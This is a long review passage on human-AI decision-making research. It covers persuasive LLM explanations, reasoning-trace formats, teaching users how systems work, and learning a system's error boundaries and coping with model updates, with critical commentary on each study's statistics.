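Language models can write a persuasive paragraph in support of almost anything. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested what such paragraphs add to a model's prediction. Their 320 participants read a table of facts about either a student or an adult, and judged whether the student would pass a course or whether the adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants got no explanation, and the rest read one that the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

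The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but they made people follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This is what we would expect if the verifiability argument is right, because no fact in the table, such as a student's hours of study, can prove that the student passed. A paragraph about those facts can only make the prediction sound better.

A study of real decisions had a similar result. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, people screening entries to a social-impact competition made better choices when they saw an AI's recommendations. Adding written explanations made them follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their choices further.

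*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared written explanations with other kinds of help. In the first study, 27 people did visual puzzles that involved choosing the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. They gave an answer, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their answer at each stage. The explanation was either a paragraph by the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced a different model.

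Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when the answer appeared but rose with the explanation, so the explanation made them more confident without making them more accurate. It didn't visibly mislead them either. In the cases where the AI was wrong and the researchers could compare the two stages, people were right about a third of the time both before and after they saw the explanation.

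In the second study, 100 people in five groups of 20 each attempted ten puzzles. One group worked alone and got 24.6% right. The other four groups saw AI answers, of which six were right and four wrong. One of these groups saw only the answer, while the other three also saw either a written explanation, a heat map, or the probability the model gave to each of the eight options. When the AI was wrong, people with the written explanation still found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people with the probabilities. Each group saw 80 wrong answers in total, four per person, so these rates amount to 13 and 30 correct responses.

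An earlier version of the paper concluded that explanations make people more confident and more reliant on an AI without improving their decisions, and sometimes make those decisions worse. It called this a "persuasion paradox". The current version has a different title and no longer makes that claim. It reports that the differences in recovery among the four groups with AI answers were not statistically significant (*p* = .055).

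That figure means that if the form of help made no difference, groups at least this far apart would occur by chance in about 55 of every 1,000 such experiments. Researchers conventionally treat a result as significant only below 50 in 1,000. A result just above that threshold does not show that explanations are harmless, because a study with 20 people in a group could easily miss a real effect. But the test covers all four groups together, and 16.2% and 37.5% are the lowest and highest of the four. Picking the two extremes after seeing the results will produce a wide gap more often than *p* = .055 suggests. The change of wording presents the result as a possibility that needs further testing rather than as a finding.

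A follow-up would also have to fix a problem in the design, which gave people with explanations different puzzles and different errors from people with probabilities. The written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from DCNet, a smaller program trained on this kind of puzzle. The researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group so that every group got six right answers and four wrong ones. Some of the gap may come from these differences.

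"Recovery" counts only people who rejected the AI's wrong answer and then found the correct one among the remaining seven. Someone who noticed the error but couldn't solve the puzzle counts as a failure. People working alone solved only about a quarter of their puzzles, so a low recovery rate doesn't prove that people failed to notice the errors. People with explanations also accepted more of the AI's right answers, 84.2% against 75.8% for people with probabilities, and the two groups ended up close overall. The figures work out to 57% correct with explanations and 60.5% with probabilities.

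Cohen and colleagues then tested verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and the ranking of the groups changed. Eighty people again saw six right and four wrong answers, this time from ChatGPT-5. The group shown the model's own written explanations got 72.5% of the questions right and was the only one of the four to beat the AI's own 60%. The other groups scored 55.5% with explanations written by human experts, 48.5% with only the AI's answers, and 47.0% with probabilities.

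The group that saw the model's explanations also recovered from the largest share of errors, 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only the answers. The strength of the evidence for that difference is unclear, because the paper reports identical test results for recovery and accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake. The advantage in accuracy is large and clearly significant.

The earlier version of the paper attributes the contrast to the format. A written explanation suits a verbal puzzle, but people solving a visual puzzle have to translate the sentences back into shapes. The prompts may also have contributed. For the visual puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to justify the option it thought best. For the LSAT questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four options, so people could weigh the case for the right answer even when the AI had chosen a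 wrong one, much as Fok and Weld imagined with paths to all three exits. The study wasn't designed to separate these two causes, but designers could easily test the second by showing some people the reasons for every option and others only the reasons for the chosen one.

Probabilities did not help users more reliably than explanations did. On the visual puzzles, DCNet tended to spread its probabilities more widely when it was likely to be wrong, which gave users some warning. On the LSAT questions, the researchers asked the chatbot how confident it was in each option, and it often reported very high confidence in its choice whether or not that choice was right.

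Where a system's probabilities help show which answers may be wrong, a designer could use them to spare people some of the checking. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers to the visual puzzles would have been if the system had accepted DCNet's answer whenever its first choice led its second by more than ten percentage points, and had kept the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for people who saw the same probabilities. They recalculated this from one group's answers and did not test the rule with new people. Under this rule, the system's own confidence also determines which answers a person can correct.

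### Six ways to show the same reasoning

Many chatbots now show a reasoning trace with each answer. A trace might help a reader spot a mistake even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked which layout is easiest to check.

The researchers had GPT-5 answer arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and kept only the problems it got right in all six. They then planted a single error in some of the traces, such as a wrong sum or a premise that contradicted the problem. Fifty people, recruited through class announcements at the researchers' university, each looked for errors in one problem, shown in all six formats in random order. Reporting an error in a correct trace counted as a false alarm. At the end, participants chose a favourite format.

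| Format | Favourite of | False alarms | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 people | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Step by step | 11 | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Step by step, with the level of agreement among several attempts | 0 | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then the solution | 13 | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 11 | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 7 | 17.4% | 52.2% |

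Plain steps did best on both checking tests. Plans and smaller problems, which 24 people in total preferred, produced more than twice the rate of false alarms. Plans were also poor at helping people find real errors. Lim and colleagues suggest that added structure can make reasoning look clearer while hiding mistakes or drawing attention to the wrong place. In a separate part of the study, about two in five people missed where the reasoning changed direction, even in formats that marked the change.

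Each participant saw each format at most once in the error test, so each percentage is based on a few dozen judgements at most. The rates for step-by-step traces and for smaller problems are consistent with 2 false alarms in 26 and 5 in 24, a difference of three people. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons, but the gap between plain steps and plans in locating errors, 95.5% against 57.1%, is harder to attribute to chance than the difference in false alarms. Participants could also have used one version of a problem to find the error in another, and the researchers planted errors in the factual problems in only two of the six formats.

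The preference for structure is weak too. Plans beat plain steps as the overall favourite by only 13 votes to 11, and when Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to detect, plain steps came first with 16 votes. People more clearly misjudged the smaller-problems format, which they chose most often as the best for evaluating an answer critically and for locating an error. In practice, it came second to plain steps for locating errors, but it was also the format in which people most often saw errors that weren't there.

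## Teaching users how a system works

Teaching users how the system works might help them with all of its answers, whereas an explanation beside one answer helps, at best, with that answer. A tenant with a structural mental model (an understanding of how the chatbot works inside) might guess that its deadlines are less reliable when nothing is attached, without first sending a wrong one.

Experiments with music recommenders and a program that sorts messages suggest that teaching users how a system works is effective and may help them get more out of the system. A more recent experiment with a writing assistant suggests that such teaching can backfire.

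### A lesson about a music recommender

In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) built an internet radio service called AuPair and gave it to 62 people, only one of whom was familiar with computer science. A listener started a station by naming an artist and then adjusted it by rating songs, asking for something more energetic, or setting rules such as never playing music from the 1980s. The researchers called these adjustments debugging, which only the listener could do because nobody else could say whether the station was playing the right songs.

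Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. Thirty people, chosen at random, had another 15 minutes on how the recommender worked. They learned how it used the words people apply to artists to decide which artists were similar, and where it got those words, such as music charts and Facebook pages. Because the recommender compared artists this way, a distinctive word like "Merseybeat" steered a station better than a common one like "oldies".

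The researchers measured mental models with six multiple-choice questions, which they asked on the first day and again on the fifth, after people had used the service at home. Each question described a goal, such as hearing more artists similar to the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. People also reported how many options they could rule out, which gave a confidence rating from 1 to 4. The score was

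score = sum over the six questions of (correctness × confidence)

where correctness was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Someone who was certain and always wrong would score −24, and someone who was certain and always right would score +24.

The people who had the extra lesson scored clearly higher on both the first day and the fifth. The others' scores didn't change significantly as they used the radio, but their confidence that they understood the system rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, level with that of the people who had taken the lesson.

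It is less clear whether the lesson led to better radio stations. People who had it were not significantly more satisfied with their playlists, and a high score at the end of the study didn't predict satisfaction either. People whose scores rose most between the first day and the fifth were more likely to think that adjusting the station had been worth the effort, but improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in participants' answers. The link between improvement and satisfaction fell just short of statistical significance.

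Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A listener whose adjustments happened to work would have learned from them and had a reason to call them worthwhile. Kulesza and colleagues doubt that the adjustments alone did the teaching, because people who adjusted more improved more only among those who had taken the lesson. Perhaps the lesson prepared them to learn from the results of their adjustments.

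People who received the lesson reported no more mental effort or frustration than the others, and 22 of the 30 finished the study more confident about using unfamiliar software, compared with 16 of the other 32. People without the lesson tended to complain that the system was "confusing" or "complex", while people with it were more likely to call it "simplistic".

### The truth and the whole truth

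Few products can come with a human tutor, so the next study used written explanations. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished two qualities of an explanation that designers can vary separately. An explanation is sound to the extent that its content is true of the system ("nothing but the truth") and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system ("the whole truth").

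If the model did take "21 days" from clause 9, the note beside the tenant's deadline is perfectly sound. It is still very incomplete, because it leaves out what the chatbot does when there is no lease. A note claiming that the chatbot looks up every deadline in the user's documents would cover more cases but be false.

The study had 17 participants, none with a background in computer science. Each named five artists. A new recommender then searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music service Last.fm for the 15 whose listening was most similar, and picked out other artists those people played. To choose songs, it combined the predictions of 100 decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to features such as loudness, tempo and "danceability". Participants listened to as many as eight of the recommended songs while reading explanations on paper, in one of four versions:

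| Version | Reasons given for each song | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the trees actually used | All 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, a diagram of the whole process |
| Medium on both | One simpler tree that approximated the 100 | 10 similar listeners, the system's certainty |
| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the trees actually used | 5 similar listeners |
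| Complete but unsound | A single feature, such as loudness | All 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, a diagram of the whole process |

After each song, a researcher asked why the participant thought the system had recommended it. The mental model score was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

Three of the four highest scores came from people with the fullest explanations, and people with the two less complete versions did worst. The researchers had expected the sound and complete version to overwhelm people and the medium version to be the best compromise. Detailed reasons worked particularly badly without the wider picture. People who saw the real trees spent much of their attention on them and expressed uncertainty, or asked for more detail, about twice as often as the rest. The diagram of the whole process seems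 to have helped those who had it understand the trees.

Oversimplified explanations made people suspicious. One participant who saw only one feature per song couldn't understand why the explanation "keeps going back to" loudness. The three people who trusted the explanations least were all in this participant's group. They were right to doubt the explanations' accuracy, but also wrongly thought important information was missing.

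Even good explanations left gaps in participants' understanding. Every participant assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though all four versions included a full list of what it used. One woman read the list several times and still asked whether the computer took lyrics into account.

The study had four or five people per version and no significance tests, so these results are suggestive at most. The scoring also favours longer explanations, because someone who has read about the whole process has more correct things to say about it. The study is therefore stronger evidence that lay users can understand a full explanation than that they benefit from it. Participants had no way to adjust the recommender, and those who understood it better were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with its songs.

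### Correcting a system through its explanation

In the third study, people could act on the explanations they read. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, proposed "explanatory debugging", in which a system shows the reasons for its predictions and lets users correct those reasons directly. They argued that explanations should be sound and as complete as possible without overwhelming users. Users should also be able to see what each correction changed and undo it, and the system should never ignore a correction.

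Their prototype, EluciDebug, looked like an email program that sorted messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. It used a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that combines the sizes of the folders with the words in the message:

odds of hockey = (hockey messages ÷ baseball messages) × (hockey-to-baseball ratio for each word, multiplied together)

A word's ratio is how many times more likely it is to appear in a hockey message than in a baseball message. If the folders are the same size and "Canadian" is twice as likely to appear in a hockey message, a new message that contains the word once, and no other evidence, has 2 to 1 odds of being about hockey, or a 67% probability. If the baseball folder held twice as many messages as the hockey folder, the odds would be even.

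EluciDebug displayed each word as a pair of bars, one for each sport. A user who thought "Canadian" deserved more weight could drag its hockey bar up until the system treated the word as, for example, four times as likely to appear in a hockey message. With folders of equal size, that would raise the probability of hockey to 80%. Users could also add or remove words, and arrows showed which predictions had become more or less certain as a result.

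The experiment involved 77 people who had taken no more than an introductory programming course. They had 30 minutes to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible, starting with ten sorted messages and 1,185 unsorted ones. Forty people had the explanations and could change the words. The other 37 could only tell the program which folder a message belonged in.

Afterwards, everyone took a test of their mental models. They saw three messages about swimming and tennis that a similar program had supposedly learned from, then predicted how the program would sort 12 more and gave a reason for each prediction. The researchers scored only the reasons. People who had used the explanations averaged 15.8 out of 24, compared with 10.4 for the others.

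Both groups did well when an obvious word, such as the name of a sport, determined the program's choice of topic. Most of the gap between them came from words with no natural connection to either topic, which influenced the program only because they had appeared in the messages it learned from. On these, people with the explanations scored 6.8 out of 8 and the others scored 2.8. Hardly anyone in either group understood the effect of folder size.

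The test was not quite fair, however, because people in the group with explanations could see a chart of the important words while they answered. Some of their advantage may have come from reading the chart rather than from what they had learned, though this matters less for a product that always displays the chart.

The explanations also seemed to improve the sorting. The group with explanations reached an F1 score of 0.85, and the other group reached 0.77. F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1 and falls when a program puts messages in a folder where they don't belong or misses ones that do. Each correction by people with explanations also improved the program about twice as much as each correction by the other group.

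But EluciDebug sorted messages using a short list of words, chosen partly so that people could read it. When the researchers recalculated the results using every word in the messages people had labelled, the group without explanations scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. That group had labelled an average of 182 messages each, compared with 47 in the group with explanations. The group with explanations spent time adjusting the program's reasons that they could have spent labelling messages, and a less readable program would have made better use of the labelled messages.

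People who understood the program better also tended to end up with a more accurate program, but the correlation was weak (0.28) and doesn't establish that understanding caused the greater accuracy. One group had both the explanations and extra controls, and the other had neither. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that explanations alone would frustrate people, who could see what was wrong without being able to fix it, but they did not test this.

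### A writing assistant with planted errors

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked whether a structural mental model would make people better at supervising an AI writing assistant. They had good reason to expect it would, since drivers who understand how adaptive cruise control works, for example, are better at overriding it when it acts unsafely than drivers who only know how to operate it.

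They recruited 48 people who used English daily and had written cover letters before, but knew little about AI writing tools. Each person had 15 minutes, or 20 if they needed it, to write a letter applying for a customer service job. When participants pressed the Tab key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue, written by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They could also type instructions such as "use positive language".

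The researchers had the model rewrite two of every five suggestions so that each contained a spelling or grammar mistake. They chose this kind of mistake because it is clear, easy to correct, and unlikely to cause disagreement.

Half the participants, chosen at random, first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video with the same material plus an explanation of how the assistant worked. This second group learned that a language model generated suggestions from the text so far, that the system filtered these before displaying them, and that different opening sentences or instructions led to different suggestions.

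People did learn from the longer video. Its viewers averaged 6.1 out of 7 on a test, compared with 5.2 for the others. For instance, 79% of its viewers knew that the system filtered the suggestions, compared with 21% of the others.

Rismani and colleagues predicted that people who had seen the longer video would accept fewer faulty suggestions and write cleaner letters. The opposite happened. Grammarly, a writing checker, flagged more language errors per word in their letters (*d* = 0.67). The gap between the two groups' averages was about two thirds of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual letters varied. The group with the shorter video made about 1.6 errors per 100 words, or about five in a 300-word letter. If the other group's letters varied to a similar degree, they had about two more errors each at that length.

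People who had seen the longer video also accepted more faulty suggestions, about 1.1 per 100 words of letter compared with 0.6. Both groups still did better than chance. Faulty suggestions made up 23% of those accepted after the longer video and 15% after the shorter one, whereas picking at random would have given 40%. In interviews, most people said they had noticed mistakes.

### How much the result can bear

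The two groups did not differ significantly on most of the other measures. They requested, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates, gave a similar number of instructions, and wrote a similar share of the text themselves. Two of the researchers rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone, and found no difference between the groups. Participants in both groups also gave similar ratings for the quality of their letters, the usefulness of the assistant, and their sense of control and ownership.

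The assistant's average rating for ease of use was higher with the longer video (4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.9), but the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = .022). The researchers had lowered the threshold for significance from .05 to .01 because they were testing five aspects of people's experience, which raised the risk of a chance finding.

The researchers made no similar allowance for the tests on behaviour and writing. The study made 14 comparisons, counting one test for each measure tied to a prediction and one for each of the three quality ratings. If the videos had made no difference and the tests were independent, there would still be about an even chance of at least one result below .05. The analysis of faulty suggestions was exploratory, added to help explain a result the researchers already had. Of its two measures, the number of faulty suggestions per word was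 significant (*p* = .015), but the share of accepted suggestions that were faulty was not (*p* = .084).

The paper also, oddly, reports a one-sided test for the errors in the letters. Such a test looks for a difference in only one direction, and this difference ran against the prediction. This matters less because a two-sided test on the same figures gives a *p* of about .025, which would still count as significant on its own.

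The group that saw the shorter video also had more native English speakers (16 of 24) than the group that saw the longer one (10 of 24), which might affect the groups' grammar. People wrote around 60% of their letters themselves, and Grammarly's count includes any mistakes in those parts.

Rismani and colleagues checked whether native language affected how many faulty suggestions people accepted, and found no significant effect. But in the same analysis, the effect of the video was no longer significant (*p* = .073 for faulty suggestions per word and .132 for their share). They report no such check for errors in the finished letters, where language seems most likely to matter. With only 48 people, the effects of the video and native language are hard to separate.

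The pilot study had the opposite result. Among its eight participants, 11% of the suggestions accepted by people with the structural description were faulty, compared with 22% for the others. The researchers used this difference to decide how many people to recruit for the main study. The main study was six times larger and deserves more weight, but the reversal suggests that this measure varies a great deal from person to person. The experiment is better evidence that the lesson failed to improve people's checking than that it made their checking worse.

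### Whether understanding leads to overtrust

Rismani and colleagues suggest that the effect, if it is real, may reflect overtrust. Explaining how the assistant works could have made it seem competent, and people may then have relied on it too much. They offer this as a "useful lens" rather than a definitive explanation. They did not ask participants directly how much they trusted the assistant. The closest question was whether its suggestions were free of errors. People who had seen the longer video averaged 2.1 out of 5 and the others 1.7, so both groups mostly disagreed, and the difference was not significant.

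Learning how AI works doesn't always increase trust. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an experiment in which 141 people played the role of a language model going through its training. Afterwards, they reported higher AI literacy than 133 people in a comparison group, but their average trust fell from 5.1 to 4.7. Trust fell by a similar amount in the comparison group, perhaps because both activities covered the limitations of AI. A lesson's effect on trust may therefore depend more on what it teaches about a system's failures than on what it teaches about how the system works.

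The errors in the cover letters have other possible explanations. Rismani and colleagues think people who knew more about the assistant may have paid more attention to the content of its suggestions than to the spelling. They also point out that accepting an occasional mistake can make sense for someone who cares more about finishing a letter quickly than about polishing it.

Tiredness is another possible explanation. The first test question was whether the assistant worked without AI. Five of the 24 people who watched the longer video got it wrong, while everyone in the other group got it right. The researchers suspect that these five misread the question, and they mention the longer video as a possible reason. Someone who misreads a question could also overlook a wrong verb ending.

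### Why the lesson may have helped in one case and not the other

The two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to. The 2013 study found a slightly negative relationship between understanding and satisfaction, although Rismani and colleagues cite it as evidence that teaching people how a recommender works made them more satisfied with its output. In the 2012 study, the lesson itself had no significant effect on satisfaction. None of the three earlier studies tested whether people could catch mistakes in individual outputs, which was the main question in the cover letter experiment.

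The lessons also differed in how useful they were for the task. Learning about AuPair helped people choose words that would steer a station. An explanation of how the suggestions were filtered didn't help people notice a wrong verb in a cover letter, because that required knowing English grammar.

After the model had written its original suggestions, a second request made it insert the planted mistakes, so they did not come from the process that the video described. The explanation may have been sound, but it did not cover the source of the mistakes. A viewer who took the lesson seriously might even have become less watchful, because a system that picks likely continuations should usually produce grammatical sentences. Nobody has tested this, but it could explain the result without any general tendency for understanding to lead to overtrust.

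*Follow the Successful Herd* (Brachman, Pan and colleagues, 2023) also provides evidence that what users are taught matters. The study tested a system that turned written requests into small automations, such as posting a message whenever someone fills in a form. In it, 252 people described three automations in their own words, with up to five attempts at each. After a failed attempt, some people saw how the system had processed their sentence, for instance through highlights on the words it had matched to its list of apps and actions. Others saw words and phrases that had worked for previous users.

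People who saw the successful phrases fixed their failed requests more often than people who saw the highlighted words or the system's next-best guesses, but the researchers found no difference in mental models between the versions. Across the study, 59% of people mentioned that the system matched keywords, which was correct but often not enough. Many got stuck because they copied terms such as "formentry" from the task, when the system needed "form entry". They could learn this from someone else's successful phrase, but not from knowing that the system matched keywords.

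Brachman and colleagues report no significant advantage for the phrases over no explanation. The suggestions also came from people who had attempted the same task, whereas a real product would have to guess the user's task.

The systems also differed in what users could correct. A change to an AuPair station or to EluciDebug's list of words affected everything the system did next, so understanding the system could help users repeatedly. People writing cover letters could reject a suggestion, edit it or type an instruction, but none of this changed the assistant, which would still plant mistakes in two of the next five. If people weigh the effort of checking against its reward, as they seemed to in the maze experiments, the cover letter writers had less reason to use what they had learned.

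An experiment could test both explanations together. One group would learn how the assistant works and another would learn what mistakes it tends to make. Half of each group would be able to make lasting corrections to it. No study here did this, so the current evidence can't show which difference matters more.

Explanatory debugging would be much harder to apply to a chatbot than to EluciDebug. The researchers chose a simple classifier because they could explain nearly all of it, and users could both understand and adjust it through a short list of words. A language model has no such list, so the tenant can tell a chatbot never to invent deadlines, but has no bars to drag and no arrows showing which future letters the instruction will change.

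A general lesson for the tenant would therefore have to focus on when the chatbot gets deadlines wrong, because knowing how it generates text doesn't tell the tenant which sentence of the letter to check.

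## Learning where a system fails, and again after an update

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, focus on when a system errs rather than how it works, and study how people learn its error boundary from experience. In their notation, the boundary is a function *f*. For an input *x* and the system's output *h*(*x*),

*f*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = true if the output is correct, false if it is wrong

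The user's mental model is another function, *m*(*x*′), which is true for cases where the user trusts the system. Its input is *x*′ because the user may not see the same features of a case as the system does. A doctor, for example, may know that a patient skips tablets even though the hospital's records don't show it. The user accepts a wrong answer if *m* is true and *f* is false, and redoes work the system had done correctly if *m* is false and *f* is true.

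*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* reports a large online study in which people played a game with an AI partner. Players who won more often were better at estimating the partner's abilities, though they may just have been paying closer attention. The paper argues that giving people an adequate picture of an AI requires analysing how it behaves as well as understanding the technology.

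### A game about when to trust Marvin

In a study by Bansal and colleagues, participants played assembly-line workers who had to say whether each object was defective. An AI named Marvin gave its verdict, and the worker could accept it or press a "compute" button, which supplied the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right verdict earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. The researchers made up the rule for defects at random, so participants couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

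If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting its verdict earns on average

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents

This is positive only when *p* is above 0.8, so a worker who accepted every verdict from a Marvin that was right 80% of the time would earn nothing overall.

Most people improved with practice, but not smoothly. In one worker's game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The worker lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those, then lost more on small blue ones. After learning to override Marvin on the blue ones too, the worker accepted its recommendation on another small red circle and lost again. The worker began to distrust Marvin on all small circles only after that loss. Most of the mistakes came before round 45.

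Workers earned more when one rule described the errors, such as "red and square", than when it took two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". They also tended to earn less when objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

Workers also found it harder to learn when to trust Marvin if its errors followed the rule less consistently. When Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, and right about all the others, workers still improved over the game. But when Marvin was also wrong about 15% of the objects outside the rule, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to half. The payoffs may partly explain this. Outside the rule, accepting earned only 1 cent on average, so a worker who never worked out the pattern lost little by pressing the button.

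Bansal and colleagues conclude that two equally accurate systems can produce different results, and that a developer may do better with a slightly less accurate one whose errors are easier to learn. That seems right, but the game probably makes learning a system's errors look easier than it is. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, which may also have removed people who tried and failed to learn. The workers also found out after every round whether they had been right, while the tenant may never hear that a letter had the wrong deadline.

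### When the errors move

Having learned where a system fails, a user can lose that knowledge overnight when the developer updates it. A companion paper by the same researchers, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, found that a more accurate model can make the person and the AI perform worse together if it introduces errors where the person had learned to trust it. The paper measures this risk with a compatibility score:

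compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

In a hypothetical batch of 100 objects, the old Marvin is wrong about all 20 small circles and right about everything else. An experienced worker accepts the 80 correct verdicts, presses the button for the 20 small circles and earns 320 cents. The developer has two possible updates. Update A gets every small circle right but is wrong about ten blue squares that the old version got right. Update B is still wrong about 12 small circles, all red, and makes no other errors.

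| Version | Right verdicts | Compatibility | Earnings with old habits | Earnings after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | – | 320 cents | – |
| Update A | 90 | 70 ÷ 80 = 87.5% | 120 cents | 360 cents |
| Update B | 88 | 80 ÷ 80 = 100% | 320 cents | 352 cents |

Update A is more accurate than update B, but at first it cuts the worker's earnings by more than 60%. The worker keeps accepting the blue squares and loses 160 cents on them, while earning 280 cents on the other 70 accepted verdicts. If the worker takes one whole batch to find the new errors, A starts 200 cents behind B. It then gains 8 cents on B per batch, so it needs another 25 batches to catch up.

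A developer can take this into account during training. Training normally tries to reduce a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are. The companion paper adds a penalty for being wrong where the old version was right:

total loss = loss on all cases + λ × loss on the cases the old version got right

The developer sets λ, the weight of the penalty. If each error counts as 1, update A has a total loss of 10 + 10λ and update B has a loss of 12, so B looks better only when λ is above 0.2.

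Compatibility mainly helps people who already have an accurate mental model. Someone who accepts every verdict would earn 200 cents with A and only 160 with B, because A makes fewer errors overall and this person has no useful habits for the update to disrupt. To calculate the score, a developer also has to know which outputs are right, which is easy for circles and squares but much harder for letters. In the tenant's case, update A would be like a chatbot that stops inventing deadlines when there is no lease but starts misreading the leases people attach.

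### Learning the limits of a speech translator

Marvin's errors depended on a few visible features, but a translated sentence can go wrong in many ways. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could learn the error boundary of a system that translates spoken French into English.

The 45 participants had basic, intermediate or fluent French. For each of 16 short passages, they could listen to the French, read the machine's English translation and see a multiple-choice question about the passage. They then chose which sentences, if any, to send to a professional translator. Another AI answered the question from the resulting text, so participants couldn't rely on their own general knowledge.

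Participants earned 12 points for a right answer if they had requested no new translations. Requests reduced this reward in proportion to the share of the passage's sentences they sent, so sending one sentence out of four left 9 points and sending all four left none. Participants lost 6 points if they missed a mistranslation and answered wrongly because of it. Eleven of the 16 passages contained a mistranslation.

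People with intermediate or fluent French got better at this with practice, but people with basic French did not. Those with basic French sent more sentences than necessary to avoid the penalty, and fell further below the best possible score. Even with practice, people knew only part of the error boundary. Participants averaged 45 points. If every passage had four sentences and needed at most one new translation, a perfect player would have scored 159, and someone who never asked for help would have scored −6.

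A simple error boundary doesn't help people who aren't looking at the feature that defines it. Participants learned most readily from translations that sounded incomplete or unnatural, and from errors due to noise or similar-sounding words. They had the most trouble with errors related to the topic, although topic was a useful guide. They knew that every passage would be about sport or science, and the passages with harmful errors were mostly about sport, while the others were mostly about science.

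Someone could have told them where the system fails, in a line such as "makes more mistakes on sport" that takes a few seconds to read. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test how a system performs on different groups of cases and tell users the results.

Han and colleagues instead tried two aids that applied to individual sentences. A third of the participants saw the system's transcript of the speech, and another third saw likely errors highlighted in the translation.

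| Aid | Average final score | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcript | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Highlighted errors | 38.5 | 70.0% |

People with highlights often sent any highlighted sentence to the translator, which produced more right answers but used up points. Han and colleagues conclude that transcripts helped people understand the system, while highlights encouraged overreliance. The evidence for transcripts comes mainly from people with intermediate French, who averaged 56.7 points with them and 30.0 with no aid. The difference was statistically significant, but one group had only six people and the other five. Fluent speakers did worse with transcripts, averaging 54.2 points compared with 71.0 with no aid, perhaps because they listened less carefully when they could read.

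The case against highlights depends partly on the scoring. If a mistranslation could send a patient to the wrong clinic, asking for a few unnecessary translations might be sensible. The study also didn't remove the highlights and test people again, so it doesn't show whether highlights kept them from learning. But a real product's highlights would probably be less accurate than these, which came from a program that had a correct English version of each passage.

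### First impressions

The order in which people see a system's successes and failures can also affect what they learn. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) asked students to check whether a kitchen's staff followed rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students could search 30 cooking videos with an AI that recognised actions and ingredients. It was good at finding some things, including carrots, and poor at finding others, including pineapples.

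Of the 110 students whose results counted, about half started with four rules that showed the AI's strengths, and the rest started with four that exposed its weaknesses. Everyone eventually checked the same rules. About half of each group also saw explanations, including the video segments the AI used and its confidence in each item it detected.

Students who saw the AI's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules, which Nourani and colleagues attribute to overreliance after a good first impression. Students who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well the AI recognised the things it was good at. The order accounted for only about 6% of the variation in mistakes. The two groups didn't differ clearly in how accurately they rated the AI's weak points, which suggests that the strengths-first group made more mistakes mainly because they didn't act on what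 they knew about those weak points.

Students correctly predicted the AI's response to a given image and search about 60% of the time, whether or not they had seen explanations, but those who had seen them were more confident in their predictions.

Other evidence suggests that first impressions needn't survive an update. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box drawn where a simulated AI had supposedly detected a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Whether the errors were concentrated early or late in a single session had only a small effect, mainly on difficult photographs.

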